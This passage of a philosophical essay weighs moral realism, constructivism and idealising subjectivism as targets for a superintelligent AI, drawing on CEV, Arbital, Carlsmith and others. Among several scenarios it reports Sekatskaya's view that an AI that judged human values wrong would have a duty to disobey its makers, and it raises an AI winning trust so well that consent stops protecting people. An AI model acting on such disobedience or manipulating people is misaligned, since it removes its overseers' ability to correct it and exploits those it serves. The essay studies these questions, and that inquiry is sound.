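But we can test our eyesight, and it could fail the test. You see a step, put your foot out, and either find it or fall. It's not clear that our sense of value ever faces a test like this. Darwin thought that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among these people could say that the survival of the hive is good, that evolution has made her people value whatever helps the hive survive, and that their moral beliefs are therefore roughly correct. Her argument would have the same form as Enoch's. He can reply that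 her premise is false and his is true, and if realism is true he may be right, but she would say the same about him.

Enoch's reply shows that realism is coherent. If survival is good, our situation is as he describes, and we know quite a lot about value. The reply is much less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust an AI's moral conclusions. She wants to know whether people in her position tend to be right, and the philosopher in the hive is in very nearly the same position.

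### Estimating what is right

These doubts create a practical problem for the designers of an AI. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of human values will keep a very capable AI aligned. He considers the objection that moral realism would help, since facts about how people behave might then be evidence of moral facts. He replies that we would no longer have to specify the AI's values, but the AI would have to estimate what is right. He thinks this would be difficult because realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI has found them or has only learned the biases in its sample of human behaviour.

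The first difficulty is less serious than it looks, because someone can aim an AI at moral rightness without knowing in advance which realist is right. The second is much harder, because we can't first check the AI's method against moral answers already known to be correct, the way astronomers can test a new telescope on the moon before they point it at anything unfamiliar.

Suppose an AI tries to work out how bad a chicken's suffering is by averaging human judgements, and the true answer on some scale is 10. People make individual errors, some too high and some too low, but they also share a tendency to care less about creatures unlike them, which lowers everyone's judgement by 6. If the AI averages a hundred judgements, it might get 3 or 5. If it averages a billion, the individual errors will almost entirely cancel out and it will get very close to 4. More data will make the AI more confident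 in the wrong answer, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

An idealising subjectivist might see no error here, because on her view 4 is correct relative to people who would still answer 4 after the best possible reflection. Realism, by contrast, makes it possible for all of humanity to be wrong about chickens, which many people will count in its favour, but it doesn't give us a way to find out that we are wrong.

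The AI could do more than average people's judgements. It could look for their causes and discount the judgements that seem to come from self-interest or habit. But to discount a judgement as mere habit, the AI has to assume that the habit leads people away from the truth, and Enoch's reply to Street was that some of our inherited tendencies lead us towards it. The AI could also look for inconsistencies. Here the realist has an advantage, because she can explain why consistency matters. Giovanni's three beliefs about the child and the suit can't all be true, so he is wrong about something, but the AI can't work out from the inconsistency alone which belief to give up.

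The AI therefore needs a method of inquiry, and somebody has to choose one. The designers of CEV faced much the same options, from seminars to months of prayer. Unlike an idealising subjectivist, the realist can say that some of these methods are more reliable than others whatever anyone thinks of them, so the right choice isn't arbitrary in itself. But if she can't tell which methods are more reliable, she has to guess. A doctor with two untested drugs would be in the same position if she could never learn whether a patient had recovered, because the fact about which drug works couldn't guide her choice.

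Spizzirri mainly warns about what happens once designers stop revising a system's values. Suppose they train an AI to get people's consent, at a time when this just means asking them. The AI later becomes so good at winning people's trust that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused, so asking no longer protects them. An AI that aimed at the truth about consent, rather than a fixed definition, could in principle notice this and change its behaviour. But designers who leave the AI's conclusions open can still make a lasting mistake by fixing how it reaches them. If its method treats people's agreement as evidence that it is respecting them, it will take their new trust as evidence that it is doing well.

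### Whether agreement is evidence

In other subjects, we often check a method by seeing whether people who use it independently get the same answer. If ten surveyors measure a field separately and agree, they are probably about right. Perhaps moral inquirers could test their methods the same way.

Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, discusses the thesis that moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements, meaning ones that would persist even if everyone involved were rational, open to new evidence, and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Many philosophers accept the thesis, though some deny it. It is clearly too strong if a single disagreement is enough. As Hassan notes, realism could survive a permanent dispute about whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity. The ideally coherent Caligula would disagree fundamentally with nearly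 everyone, but a realist will say that he is blind to something, as some people are blind to colours. Fundamental disagreement is a bigger problem for a realist's claim to know moral truths. If equally careful people could disagree forever about something, she needs to explain why she trusts her own side.

Many realists therefore want to show that most disagreements aren't fundamental. Michael Smith argued that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, for example about slavery, and that the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths. Michael Huemer gives the same explanation for a broad movement over many centuries against torture, war and the subjection of women.

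Hassan grants for the sake of argument that views have converged, and looks for explanations other than their being true. People give way to attractive or eloquent speakers, and they dislike standing out. In a 1930s experiment, people who had given very different estimates of how far a spot of light moved began to give similar ones once they had to report them in front of a group. Rulers reward those who share their outlook, as when early Islamic states taxed non-Muslims. People can also converge on something, such as wearing the same brands of trainers all over the world, without having discovered any truth.

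Realists reply that these explanations are too piecemeal, since it would be an odd coincidence if fear, fashion and taxes had pushed so many societies in the same direction. Hassan answers that a single social process could have caused this. Nietzsche, for instance, thought that the weak promote equality because it protects them from the strong. If so, we would expect equality to spread as people found new ways to use it to protect themselves. Hassan claims only that realists need historical evidence that good arguments changed people's minds, not that Nietzsche's account is true.

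Huemer thinks that anti-realists who would count a lack of agreement as evidence against realism must count agreement as evidence for it. Hassan denies this. Strictly speaking, Huemer is right, but the two pieces of evidence can differ greatly in strength. Suppose you think realism is 50% likely, and that views would converge with a probability of 90% if it were true and still 80% if it were false, because of the social pressures that Hassan describes. If views then converge, you should become about 53% confident in realism. If they don't, you should drop to about 33%. With numbers like these, agreement is evidence for realism, but Hassan is right that it is worth very little.

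A better test would use inquirers who don't share our history. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, considers future AI systems that derive their own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they find inconsistencies. Lu thinks current systems do none of these things. But if some moral claims are true for everyone, an AI that did all three might come to agree with us about some of those claims, at least until AI systems far surpass us in moral capacities. This exception matters because the builders of an AI aimed at moral rightness would want it to surpass us.

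If such an AI did agree with us, its agreement would be good evidence only if it hadn't got its views from us. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. An AI that has learned about right and wrong from human writing is rather like another copy of the paper. It may help us find where we contradict ourselves, but it is likely to share the errors we all make.

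Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, discusses a comparison with mathematics, where humans, AIs and extraterrestrials would all have to accept the same correct proof. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, Sekatskaya thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will come to share values without anyone forcing them to. She grants that it is still an open question what those truths are and how anyone discovers them. An AI might also discover that our values are wrong, and she thinks it would then have a duty to disobey us.

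Mathematicians agree about proofs because they largely agree about what counts as one, but Hassan points out that people have no such agreed way of settling moral disputes. A proof also shows only what follows from its assumptions. Two people can reason perfectly and get different geometries if one accepts Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and the other rejects it. Caligula and his victims seem to start from different assumptions, so better reasoning won't necessarily bring them together. Even if Caligula came to accept the moral truth, he might not act on it, since, as Sekatskaya says, people can break moral laws but not physical ones.

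Sekatskaya also suggests that humans and AIs might come to share some values even if realism is false. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to swim, and creatures that need to cooperate will probably develop a rule against killing one another. Such agreement would be welcome, but it wouldn't be evidence of stance-independent truth, and it might not last. Sekatskaya asks why an AI that could rewrite itself would keep its concern for humans once it no longer needed them.

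### Strange truths and diverging reflection

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They aren't much reassured by how far people agree today. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose, so people can agree about them while disagreeing about what they are for. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. We also can't count on whatever produced past moral progress. Groups that suffered injustice often won their rights by protesting, but chickens, of which humans kill about 200 million a day, can't protest.

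They then argue that things look bad whether or not realism is true. If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but the truth will probably strike most of them as very weird. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, they may accept the truth and ignore it. If such beliefs do necessarily motivate, people may avoid learning the truth, as someone might avoid a lecture on how much she ought to give to charity.

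If realism is false, what people ought to do is closer to what they would want, but there is little reason to expect them to agree with one another. Even two people who both decided to maximise pleasure would have to settle which of a vast range of possible experiences were the best and what kinds of brain could have them. Without an independent truth to guide them, they would be very unlikely to reach the same answers. They would also have to idealise themselves, and might choose different ways of doing so. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there might be an objectively correct procedure, but that believing in one fits badly with the suspicion of objective values that makes people subjectivists.

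Aiming an AI at moral rightness may not avoid the worry about realism. The AI would act on the truth however strange people found it, but people have to decide to build it first, and many will want to build something else if they expect the truth to be strange and demanding. Bostrom thinks that even someone who cares only about morality might do better to support a less ambitious target that has some chance of being adopted.

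Enoch answers Street by saying that evolution has left our values somewhere near the moral truth. If so, the truth shouldn't be wholly alien to us, and we can be fairly confident that it has nothing to do with helium. A realist who expects the truth to be wildly unlike anything we care about can't give Enoch's answer, and it is hard to see why she should trust her own moral judgement, or that of an AI that learned from people like her.

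A realist might say that our values are close to the truth on some subjects and far from it on others. Our ancestors dealt with pain, hunger and the care of children, so on Enoch's view our starting judgements about those subjects may be roughly right. They never had to decide how many people should exist, or whether it would be wrong to create a digital mind that enjoys being a servant. This position is plausible, but a superintelligence would have to answer exactly these unfamiliar questions, and the realist has the least reason to trust the judgements it would start from on them.

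## Whether constructivism avoids the charge

Realists believe in moral truths that hold for everyone, but they struggle to explain how anyone could find them. Constructivists hope to keep such truths without treating them as something to be discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes how Christine Korsgaard distinguishes her view from realism. Most realists think a procedure for answering moral questions is correct if it tracks truths that exist independently of it, as a surveyor's method tracks the size of a field. Korsgaard thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them.

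If a procedure makes moral claims true, as constructivists hold, we can still ask why it should be this procedure and why it should start where it does. Similarly, the draw in a raffle makes someone the winner, but somebody has to decide beforehand who may buy a ticket.

### Four starting points

John Rawls starts from the idea that citizens are free and equal. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, he imagines them agreeing on terms of cooperation behind a "veil of ignorance", which stops them from knowing who they are or what they deeply care about. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor can't hold out for taxes that suit the rich. The principles they would agree to are the principles of justice. T. M. Scanlon has a similar procedure for right and wrong, in which an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody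 could reasonably reject. People who use wheelchairs could reasonably reject a principle that let drivers block ramps, so blocking ramps is wrong. Scanlon takes it as given that people have reasons to object to some principles.

Korsgaard and Michael Smith are both constitutivists. Korsgaard assumes only that we can step back from our desires and ask whether to act on them, and she tries to derive moral norms from this ability. Smith, in his recent work, starts from what makes an agent good at being an agent.

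Sharon Street's Humean constructivism starts from whatever a particular person values, and she doesn't expect to find moral conclusions in the bare idea of valuing something. Under her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact gives you a reason to do something if the judgement that it does withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. Guardo calls this a subjectivist view because it makes your reasons depend on what you actually value.

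### What follows from a standpoint

Street's view sounds very similar to idealising subjectivism, but an idealising subjectivist asks how a hypothetical person would respond, while Street asks what your values commit you to. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) rejects the common description of constructivists as believing in a procedure. She thinks they should talk about what follows from a practical standpoint, and something can follow without anyone going through a procedure.

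In the case of Nora, the altruist with an inheritance, full information may include the novel that would make her an egoist. If it does, her idealised self wants to keep the money, so idealising subjectivism implies that she should keep it. On Street's view, we ask whether Nora's judgement that she should help the poor withstands scrutiny from her other judgements, and presumably it does. The novel's effect on her wouldn't count against that judgement unless she already thinks that its readers are wiser than she is.

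The two views coincide if idealisation only supplies facts and removes contradictions, because the ideal self will then conclude what the actual person's values already imply. Both then imply that the ideally coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. Street accepts that reasons depend on starting values in this way, and this dependence allows her to escape her own Darwinian dilemma.

Street's view gives Giovanni no better way to decide which of his three inconsistent beliefs to give up, because each fails scrutiny from the standpoint of the other two.

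### What goes in and what comes out

Shafer-Landau asked whether an ideal observer has to be honest and benevolent, and he and Mark Timmons have pressed the same kind of dilemma against constructivists. If the starting conditions of a procedure have moral content, such as a requirement that the parties treat one another as equals, the procedure doesn't explain morality, because the constructivist has already assumed some of it. If the conditions have no moral content, we have no reason to trust the result. For example, selfish bargainers who know exactly how strong they are might agree to enslave the weakest.

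Rawls can accept that his starting conditions are moral. Two children often share a cake by letting one cut and the other choose. This rule assumes that neither child deserves more, but it is still useful because equality alone doesn't determine where to cut. Rawls also had a practical aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought political argument reaches a stalemate when each side claims the only true view and accuses the other of being blind to it. A procedure built from ideas that both sides share may get them further.

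This leaves open why we should trust the shared ideas. Rawls's method of justifying moral beliefs, which he called reflective equilibrium, starts with judgements we are confident in about particular cases. We look for principles that support these judgements, revise whichever we are less sure of when they conflict, and then do the same with other people's principles and arguments. Rawls thought we could do this without deciding what moral truths are, or whether there are any.

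Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, objects that this method lets someone start with judgements that are "beyond the pale" and keep them to the end. This is especially awkward because, by Smith's account, Rawls was one of the philosophers who wanted more room for rational argument in ethics after the Second World War. Many of them could no longer believe that the Allies and the Nazis had merely wanted different things.

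Scanlon can reply that his procedure assumes facts about reasons but not about morality. Someone who needs a wheelchair ramp has a reason to object to drivers blocking it, whether or not blocking it is wrong. So he explains wrongness in terms of reasons, which is all he set out to do. But he is a realist about what makes these reasons count, so anyone who finds the realist's basic facts arbitrary will also find the basis of his procedure arbitrary.

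Street instead starts from the values that a person's standpoint already contains, so she isn't trying to get value out of nothing. She also doesn't need to show that the results are trustworthy, since on her view there is nothing outside the standpoint for them to get wrong. But if the person starts with Caligula's values, the results may include nothing moral. Korsgaard and Smith try to avoid this problem by arguing that anyone who acts has to accept the results, even though the argument starts with no moral content.

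### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard recognises that the need to act on some principle doesn't by itself establish morality, since an egoist who always does whatever benefits him also acts on a principle. Her argument therefore has to go further.

1. You can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives you a reason to act, so having the desire doesn't settle what to do.
2. To settle it, you rely on some idea of who you are, such as a nurse, a French citizen or somebody's sister. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
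3. You could give up many of these identities, but you couldn't give up all of them and still have reasons to do anything. You need them because you are a reflective creature, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature your humanity.
4. So whenever you treat anything as worth doing, you are treating your own humanity as valuable.
5. Consistency then requires you to value humanity in other people as well.

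A Mafioso has a practical identity that gives him duties to his gang. But he can't justify what he does on principles that apply to everyone, so Korsgaard thinks he fails as a rational agent.

Critics reject step 4 because a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A cure would be worthless without the disease, but that doesn't make the disease good. Korsgaard answers that some principles are part of the activity we are engaged in. A house has to provide shelter, and a builder who asks why his house should provide any hasn't understood what he is building. She thinks that valuing humanity is similarly part of acting for reasons.

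Step 5 seems weaker still. Caligula could say that his humanity matters to him and that his victims' humanity matters to them. A chess player who protects her own king and attacks her opponent's isn't being inconsistent, even though she knows that the other king matters to her opponent just as hers matters to her. Korsgaard could reply that humanity simply is valuable, whoever has it. Some critics think she tacitly relies on this claim, which would make her a realist after all.

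### Agents and shmagents

*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) raises an objection that would apply even if every step of Korsgaard's argument worked. The rules and aims of chess matter to you only if you have a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly defines agency. If we tell the shmagent that he can't act without valuing humanity, he will say that he doesn't care about acting and is happy to be a shmagent. So constitutivists can establish only what you have reason to do *if* you have a reason to be an agent.

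Constitutivists usually reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) gives two reasons. First, every other activity is also an exercise of agency, so a chess player who gives up the game to take up the violin is an agent throughout. Second, if you ask whether you should be an agent, you are already asking for reasons, which is what agents do, so you can't step outside agency to decide the question the way you can leave a chess game to decide whether to go on playing. A shmagent who argues with us is therefore not as indifferent to agency as he claims.

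Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, is also a constitutivist, but he thinks inescapability is the wrong way to defend the view. You can escape agency by taking a sleeping pill. Taking the pill is itself an action, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in your office in order to leave it doesn't make the office inescapable ("My office is not Alcatraz"). Enoch adds that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it any authority. If you have fallen off a cliff, it is pointless to ask whether you should be falling, but this doesn't show that you should.

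Silverstein thinks the answer to "Why be an agent?" depends on whether the person asking is already one. An agent might wonder whether to stop being one, for example by having a general anaesthetic or throwing himself on a grenade to save his friends. The norms of agency can settle these ordinary questions, sometimes in favour of stopping. A real shmagent isn't looking for reasons at all. The philosopher David Velleman describes him as making an "autonomish shmoice" between "alternatoids", and it's not clear that anyone owes him a reason for that. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

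These replies seem right about agency in a thin sense, on which an agent is anyone who weighs reasons and acts on them. But Caligula is an agent in this sense, and he can weigh his reasons carefully and still choose to torture people. If an agent must also value everyone's humanity, Caligula is only a shmagent, but he still plans, deliberates and gives orders, and he loses nothing by not counting as an agent. So the more morality a constitutivist builds into agency, the easier it is for someone like Caligula to do without agency. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable, and leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive norms from it.

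### Smith's change of mind

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith had tried another route to morality. To answer his own complaint that reflection could begin from any set of desires, he proposed that a desire isn't arbitrary if everybody would have it once their desires were informed, coherent and otherwise immune to criticism. "Everybody" had to include all possible beings, not only actual people. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, that would still be an accident, and other possible beings might agree on something else. Smith expected argument to bring people's beliefs about what is desirable closer together as religion lost its influence and people got better at critical thinking, and he expected their desires to follow.

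Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up with something like Scanlon's theory. To tell which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises deserve belief, which requires knowing what is desirable. But Smith had wanted to find out what is desirable by asking what ideal reasoners would agree on. In 1994 he disqualified people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't identify these people without already assuming what is desirable.

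Smith's new argument is about kinds of thing that have their own standard of success. A good parasite gets plenty of nourishment from its host at the host's expense, and we can say so without thinking it good that there are parasites. Smith takes this idea from Judith Jarvis Thomson and thinks that agents are such a kind. Agents have desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and not by luck, since they would also do so in different circumstances.

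Followers of Hume believe that an agent's reasons depend only on what he would want if he were informed and coherent. An agent could do fairly well by this standard, especially if he had even a simple habit that helped him not to act against his better judgement. But his success would be fragile. He might want things today that ruin his plans for next year, and other people might lock him up. He would be safe from them only if their desires happened to fit with his, he could dominate them, or he never met them.

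Smith therefore adds two desires to the ideal. An ideal agent wants all agents to be able to learn how to get what they want, and to get it, and he wants not to interfere with them except where they would interfere with others. Anyone who lacks these desires is open to criticism, though with enough self-control he can still act as the desires require. Ideal agents who share these desires are less likely to obstruct themselves or each other, so Smith thinks this is a better account of an ideal agent than the Humean one. If he is right, everyone has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever they want.

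Apart from that, people may do as they like. Smith used to worry that non-moral desires were arbitrary too. He now thinks he was wrong to worry, because their arbitrariness leaves each of us free to decide how to live. He and Sobel now seem to agree, at least about preferences such as which dessert to eat. Smith also concedes that the argument is very vague about how much we must help, and about how to weigh helping against not interfering or against what we want for ourselves. He expects people to settle some of this by agreeing on social rules.

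The argument works quite well against the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, at least if he starts to care when Tuesday begins. If he books an agonising operation for Tuesday, he interferes with a later self who will want to cancel it. We can criticise him without saying anything about whether pain is bad. But the argument gives us no reason to criticise the brick-eater, as long as he also helps other people and doesn't interfere with them.

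Caligula is a harder test. He would be more secure if other people wanted to help him and not to interfere with him, which gives him a reason to want *them* to have these desires. But if he is powerful enough to have nothing to fear, he gains little by having them himself. Smith can reply that Caligula would fail if he lost his power, while ideal agents among ideal neighbours would not fail if they lost theirs. This reply compares a world full of ideal agents with a world that has Caligula in it. It may show that agents in general do better when all of them are ideal, but not that each of them does better by being ideal. Similarly, parasites in general might last longer if they all cared about their hosts, but a good parasite doesn't care about its host. So Smith still has to explain why we should judge Caligula by how agents would do if everyone were ideal. Fairness would be an excellent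 reason, but appealing to it would put moral content into the starting conditions.

### Comparing the theories

The table shows which parts of each theory are open to each of the five complaints people make when they call a theory of value arbitrary.

| Theory | No reason for it | Could have been different | Lacks a rationale | Equally good answers | Unjustified favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
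| Idealising subjectivism | Basic attitudes | Basic attitudes | Some steps of idealisation | Rival ideal selves | None until we combine people's wants |
| Procedures of agreement (Rawls, Scanlon) | Shared ideas, or basic reasons | Rawls's shared ideas | Little, given what they assume | Rival principles that people could accept | Creatures that can't take part |
| Norms derived from agency (Korsgaard) | Nothing, if the argument works | Nothing, if the argument works | The step from my humanity to yours | Choices that the norms leave open | Creatures that can't reflect, without a further argument |
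| The ideal agent (Smith) | Non-moral desires | Non-moral desires | Judging agents by a world of ideal agents | How to weigh helping against not interfering | Little, since all agents count |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | Basic values | Basic values | Little, since it needs no ideal self | Ways to resolve inconsistent values | None until we combine people's values |
| Robust realism | Basic facts | Nothing, if basic truths are necessary | Little, since idealising helps us find the truth | Ties, and rival methods of inquiry | None in principle |

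Korsgaard and Smith do best on the first two complaints, but only if they can defend the steps in the third column, which are meant to show that even Caligula has reason to be moral. Street has less to defend there because she doesn't try to show this.

Smith's place in the last column is a little surprising for a theory about agency. He counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as agents because they have desires and act on them, although he thinks they are too simple to have the kind of reasons that justify our actions. If ideal agents want every agent to be able to get what it wants, then pigs matter even though they could never join in an agreement or reflect on their desires. Sharks matter for the same reason, but helping them get what they want means interfering with the seals they eat.

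## What the charge means for choosing an AI's target

Every theory in the table faces at least one of the five complaints, and a builder who waits for a theory that faces none might wait forever. But an objection to a theory of value isn't always an objection to using that theory as an AI's target.

If the ideally coherent Caligula refutes idealising subjectivism, he does so just by being possible, whereas an AI that extrapolates people's wishes only has to deal with people who exist. As far as we know, nobody alive is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If a few people would still love cruelty after any amount of reflection, the AI's builders can limit their influence without first proving them wrong.

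Other objections become more serious because an AI has to act even when there is no fact about exactly what someone values. It's vague how many grains of sand make a heap, and a good theory of heaps should preserve that vagueness. But a machine that has to clear away heaps and nothing else must either remove each pile or leave it. A philosopher can accept that there is no fact about exactly what Nora values, but an AI in charge of her inheritance still has to spend the money or leave it in the bank.

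### A process to start with

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a process for programmers to start. He didn't mean it to describe a good world, but he hopes it will lead to a "Nice Place to Live". Tarleton explains that the AI would extrapolate our wishes once and act on the result, which might mean adopting a quite different set of goals.

CEV's programmers have to show that their clauses are a sensible way to begin, but they don't have to show that the clauses define what is good. Similarly, if a village elects a committee to design a park, residents can reasonably object that the committee is made up of the mayor's cousins, but it makes no sense to object that the committee itself lacks the features of a park, such as swings.

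How much easier this is depends on whether the process can correct its early mistakes. The villagers can elect a new committee if they hate the plans. CEV can rewrite itself, but on the advice of the selves it has produced, and they may approve of the changes that made them, just as the Nora who has read the novel is glad she read it. A starting process only has to be good enough to find its own faults, which is a much lower standard than being right, but nobody knows how to test whether a process meets it.

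According to Arbital, people who disagree about values will find it easier to agree on a procedure before they know its results. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol want to agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Alice would like the AI to follow her own extrapolated wishes. But while nobody knows what those are, she can't give Carol any reason to prefer them to Bob's, so the three may as well settle on everyone's. This works only as long as people can't guess the results, and members of a small religion can already guess that counting everyone equally will favour the large ones.

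### A stopgap theory

In the comments on *On the limits of idealized values*, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, suggests that idealising subjectivism may be an "interim meta-ethics", to use until we work out what morality is. He compares it with the view that you should believe whatever an idealised version of you would believe about mathematics. That view now seems roundabout, because we can say more directly what makes a proof correct, but it might have served people quite well when they were much more confused about mathematics.

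An idealised mathematician is worth consulting because she is better at finding correct proofs, so Dai's comparison gives an AI builder a reason to consult idealised people even if idealising subjectivism is false.

Carlsmith replies that he used to think about the view in a similar way. He considered three possibilities, and idealising yourself seemed reasonable to him on all of them.

| If this is true | What you achieve by idealising yourself |
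|---|---|
| Realism, and ideal agents always come to recognise what is valuable | You find the truth |
| Realism, and ideal agents may fail to recognise what is valuable | You may miss the truth, but this was your best chance of finding it |
| Idealising subjectivism | You find out what is valuable relative to you, because your idealised attitudes make it so |

Carlsmith notes that we could run the same argument with either kind of realism as the interim theory. The argument therefore supports reflection but doesn't especially support subjectivism. It depends on the claim that reflecting in your own way is the only thing you know how to do.

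For someone building an AI, the second and third possibilities also differ in a way the argument leaves out. If the second is true, all of humanity could still be wrong about chickens after the best possible reflection. A builder who took this seriously might still have the AI consult our idealised selves, but she wouldn't want it to take irreversible actions on their advice.

Carlsmith now trusts the argument less. He thinks metaethical views affect moral ones in so many places that it is hard to stay neutral about metaethics. He also doubts that "just do your idealization procedure" is a well-defined instruction. The table requires you to have a single procedure, but the biologist is torn between two, a month of prayer and a hostile seminar.

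Dai also asks whether we should imagine our idealised selves in a world where people still use morality as they seem to now, to cooperate, to attack rivals, and to compete for status by looking virtuous or clever. Carlsmith answers that it's up to each of us. He likes to imagine a ghost that starts with his own desire for status and cares less about it as it steps back from his life. Dai doesn't see why he should imagine himself that way unless there is a normative fact that he should. CEV's designers would have to make this choice for everyone, since people who reflect in front of an audience may reach different conclusions from people who reflect alone.

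Carlsmith and Dai also disagree about how much it counts against moral realism that realists can't explain why our beliefs would match the moral facts. Carlsmith counts it heavily, while Dai thinks it is weak evidence because there may be an explanation that humans aren't yet clever enough to find. I'm not sure who is right about realism, but Dai's caution seems appropriate for someone building an AI, who would be risking other people's futures on her answer.

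*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, another online post, goes further and calls the question of whether there is a real truth about morality "practically inert". It recommends asking questions that psychologists could in principle answer: whether a series of arguments could lead people to radically different moral views that they were happy with, whether one series could lead everybody to the same views, and, if so, whether only one could. If people care mostly about outcomes, and about different ones, the post suggests something like an ideal form of quadratic voting, in which people can cast extra votes on issues that matter to them, but each extra vote costs more than the last. If everyone would like a single way of reasoning best, the post says the AI should look for it.

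Psychologists are a long way from answering these questions. One commenter says that most moral reasoning seems to come after people have made up their minds, and that attitudes can revert within days of an argument. The post's author replies that people do feel pressure to resolve conflicts between their beliefs, as when they care about animals but eat them, but isn't sure how often this radically changes their views.

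The post is right that realists and anti-realists who both plan to consult human reflection can postpone their argument for a long time. It is less convincing about a realist who thinks that reflection might fail. The post questions whether someone who insists on a view that few people would ever accept differs from an anti-realist planning a coup. That seems fair if the realist wants the AI to impose her view. But she might only want it to leave room for people to discover that they were wrong about chickens, and this would affect how she built it.

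### What a builder should worry about

Of the five complaints, the one philosophers have discussed most has the least effect on what an AI should do. You may have no reason for liking caramel, but an AI bringing you dessert should still bring caramel. It also usually doesn't matter that your attitudes could have been different. The hockey fan from Montreal still wants an ice rink, even though she might have loved rugby.

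The second point needs a qualification, because a powerful AI might do what Yudkowsky feared and change people so that they want something easier to supply than an ice rink. The builders can deal with this by having the AI consult the wishes people have, or would have, without its interference, which doesn't require showing that anyone's love of hockey was inevitable.

A missing rationale is more serious, because different procedures can produce very different results. Whether Nora gives her money away depends on whether her idealisation includes the novel. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests a safeguard against dangerous ideas. A supervising copy of a person locks several exploring copies in a room, and reads their conclusions only if they all pass a lie-detector test in which they deny having come across anything harmful. The test might catch a copy who knows that something has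 gone wrong, but a copy who has read the novel would pass, because she sincerely believes it did her good. The builders would still need their own reason to trust or distrust the novel.

When several answers are equally justified, the danger of choosing among them depends on how bad the worst one is. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could ask which he would pick from all three, give him the one he would enjoy most, or let him choose for himself. We could also work out what he would ask for if he understood that his preferences were circular, and fall back on another method if his answer depended too much on how we explained it. These methods may give him different pizzas, but he gets a decent meal from any of them. It would be much worse to refuse him food until his preferences were consistent.

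Similarly, Carlsmith thinks his idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but that basically none of the plausible ones wants to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats. He can therefore be confident that doing so would be a mistake without knowing which self to trust. A builder could likewise have the AI rely on results that nearly every reasonable procedure supports. This wouldn't help the nine people with the valley, who need a decision even though reasonable rules disagree.

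Unjustified favouritism can also change the result, as when leaving out the two children ensured that the valley stayed wild. But people can object to it even when it changes nothing. If a town council doesn't let one neighbourhood vote on a new road, the residents there have a grievance even if the road would have been approved anyway. Legitimacy matters to an AI's builder both for its own sake and because people who feel cheated may try to stop the project.

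Favouritism can return when somebody checks the results. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build something like CEV and look at what it is about to do. They see a future without glorious deaths in battle, are horrified, and change the program. If they refuse to look, they may miss a programming error that turns their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one volunteer look and send back a 1 to proceed or a 0 to stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else. This would make it much harder for them to adjust the future to their taste, but they would still have to choose the volunteer, and a Greek volunteer might well send a 0.

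### Choosing on our behalf

If Carlsmith is right that some choices create a standard, an AI that works out what we would choose and acts on it may leave out something that only we can supply. Suppose I know that you would promise to help me move house if I asked. I don't ask, so you haven't promised, and you do nothing wrong by not helping. My prediction can't replace your promise, however accurate it is. Similarly, an AI might know that the young woman would devote herself to the cello if she thought about it long enough. Until she devotes herself to it, she doesn't have the reasons to practise that her devotion would give her.

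Many of our wishes don't depend on a commitment of this kind. An AI can take the poison out of someone's orange juice without waiting for her to decide what sort of person to be. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to keep options open when the outcome depends on decisions humanity has yet to make. But an AI that could predict those decisions might conclude that nothing important was still open. Its designers would have to tell it which choices are ours to make even when it knows how we would make them.

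People can also hand a choice over to someone else. A couple who can't agree on a name for their boat might agree to let a friend pick one, and they could then regard the name as their own. But CEV's builders would be handing over choices for billions of people, most of whom had never heard of the project and so couldn't have agreed to it.

The builders could let people reject the AI's conclusions. This would leave the final choice to people alive now, but also preserve their mistakes. The Greeks, for example, would have rejected a future without glorious deaths. I doubt any design avoids this conflict entirely. It is least troubling when the AI does only what nearly everyone would thank it for and leaves people time to decide the rest.

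### Targets without extrapolation

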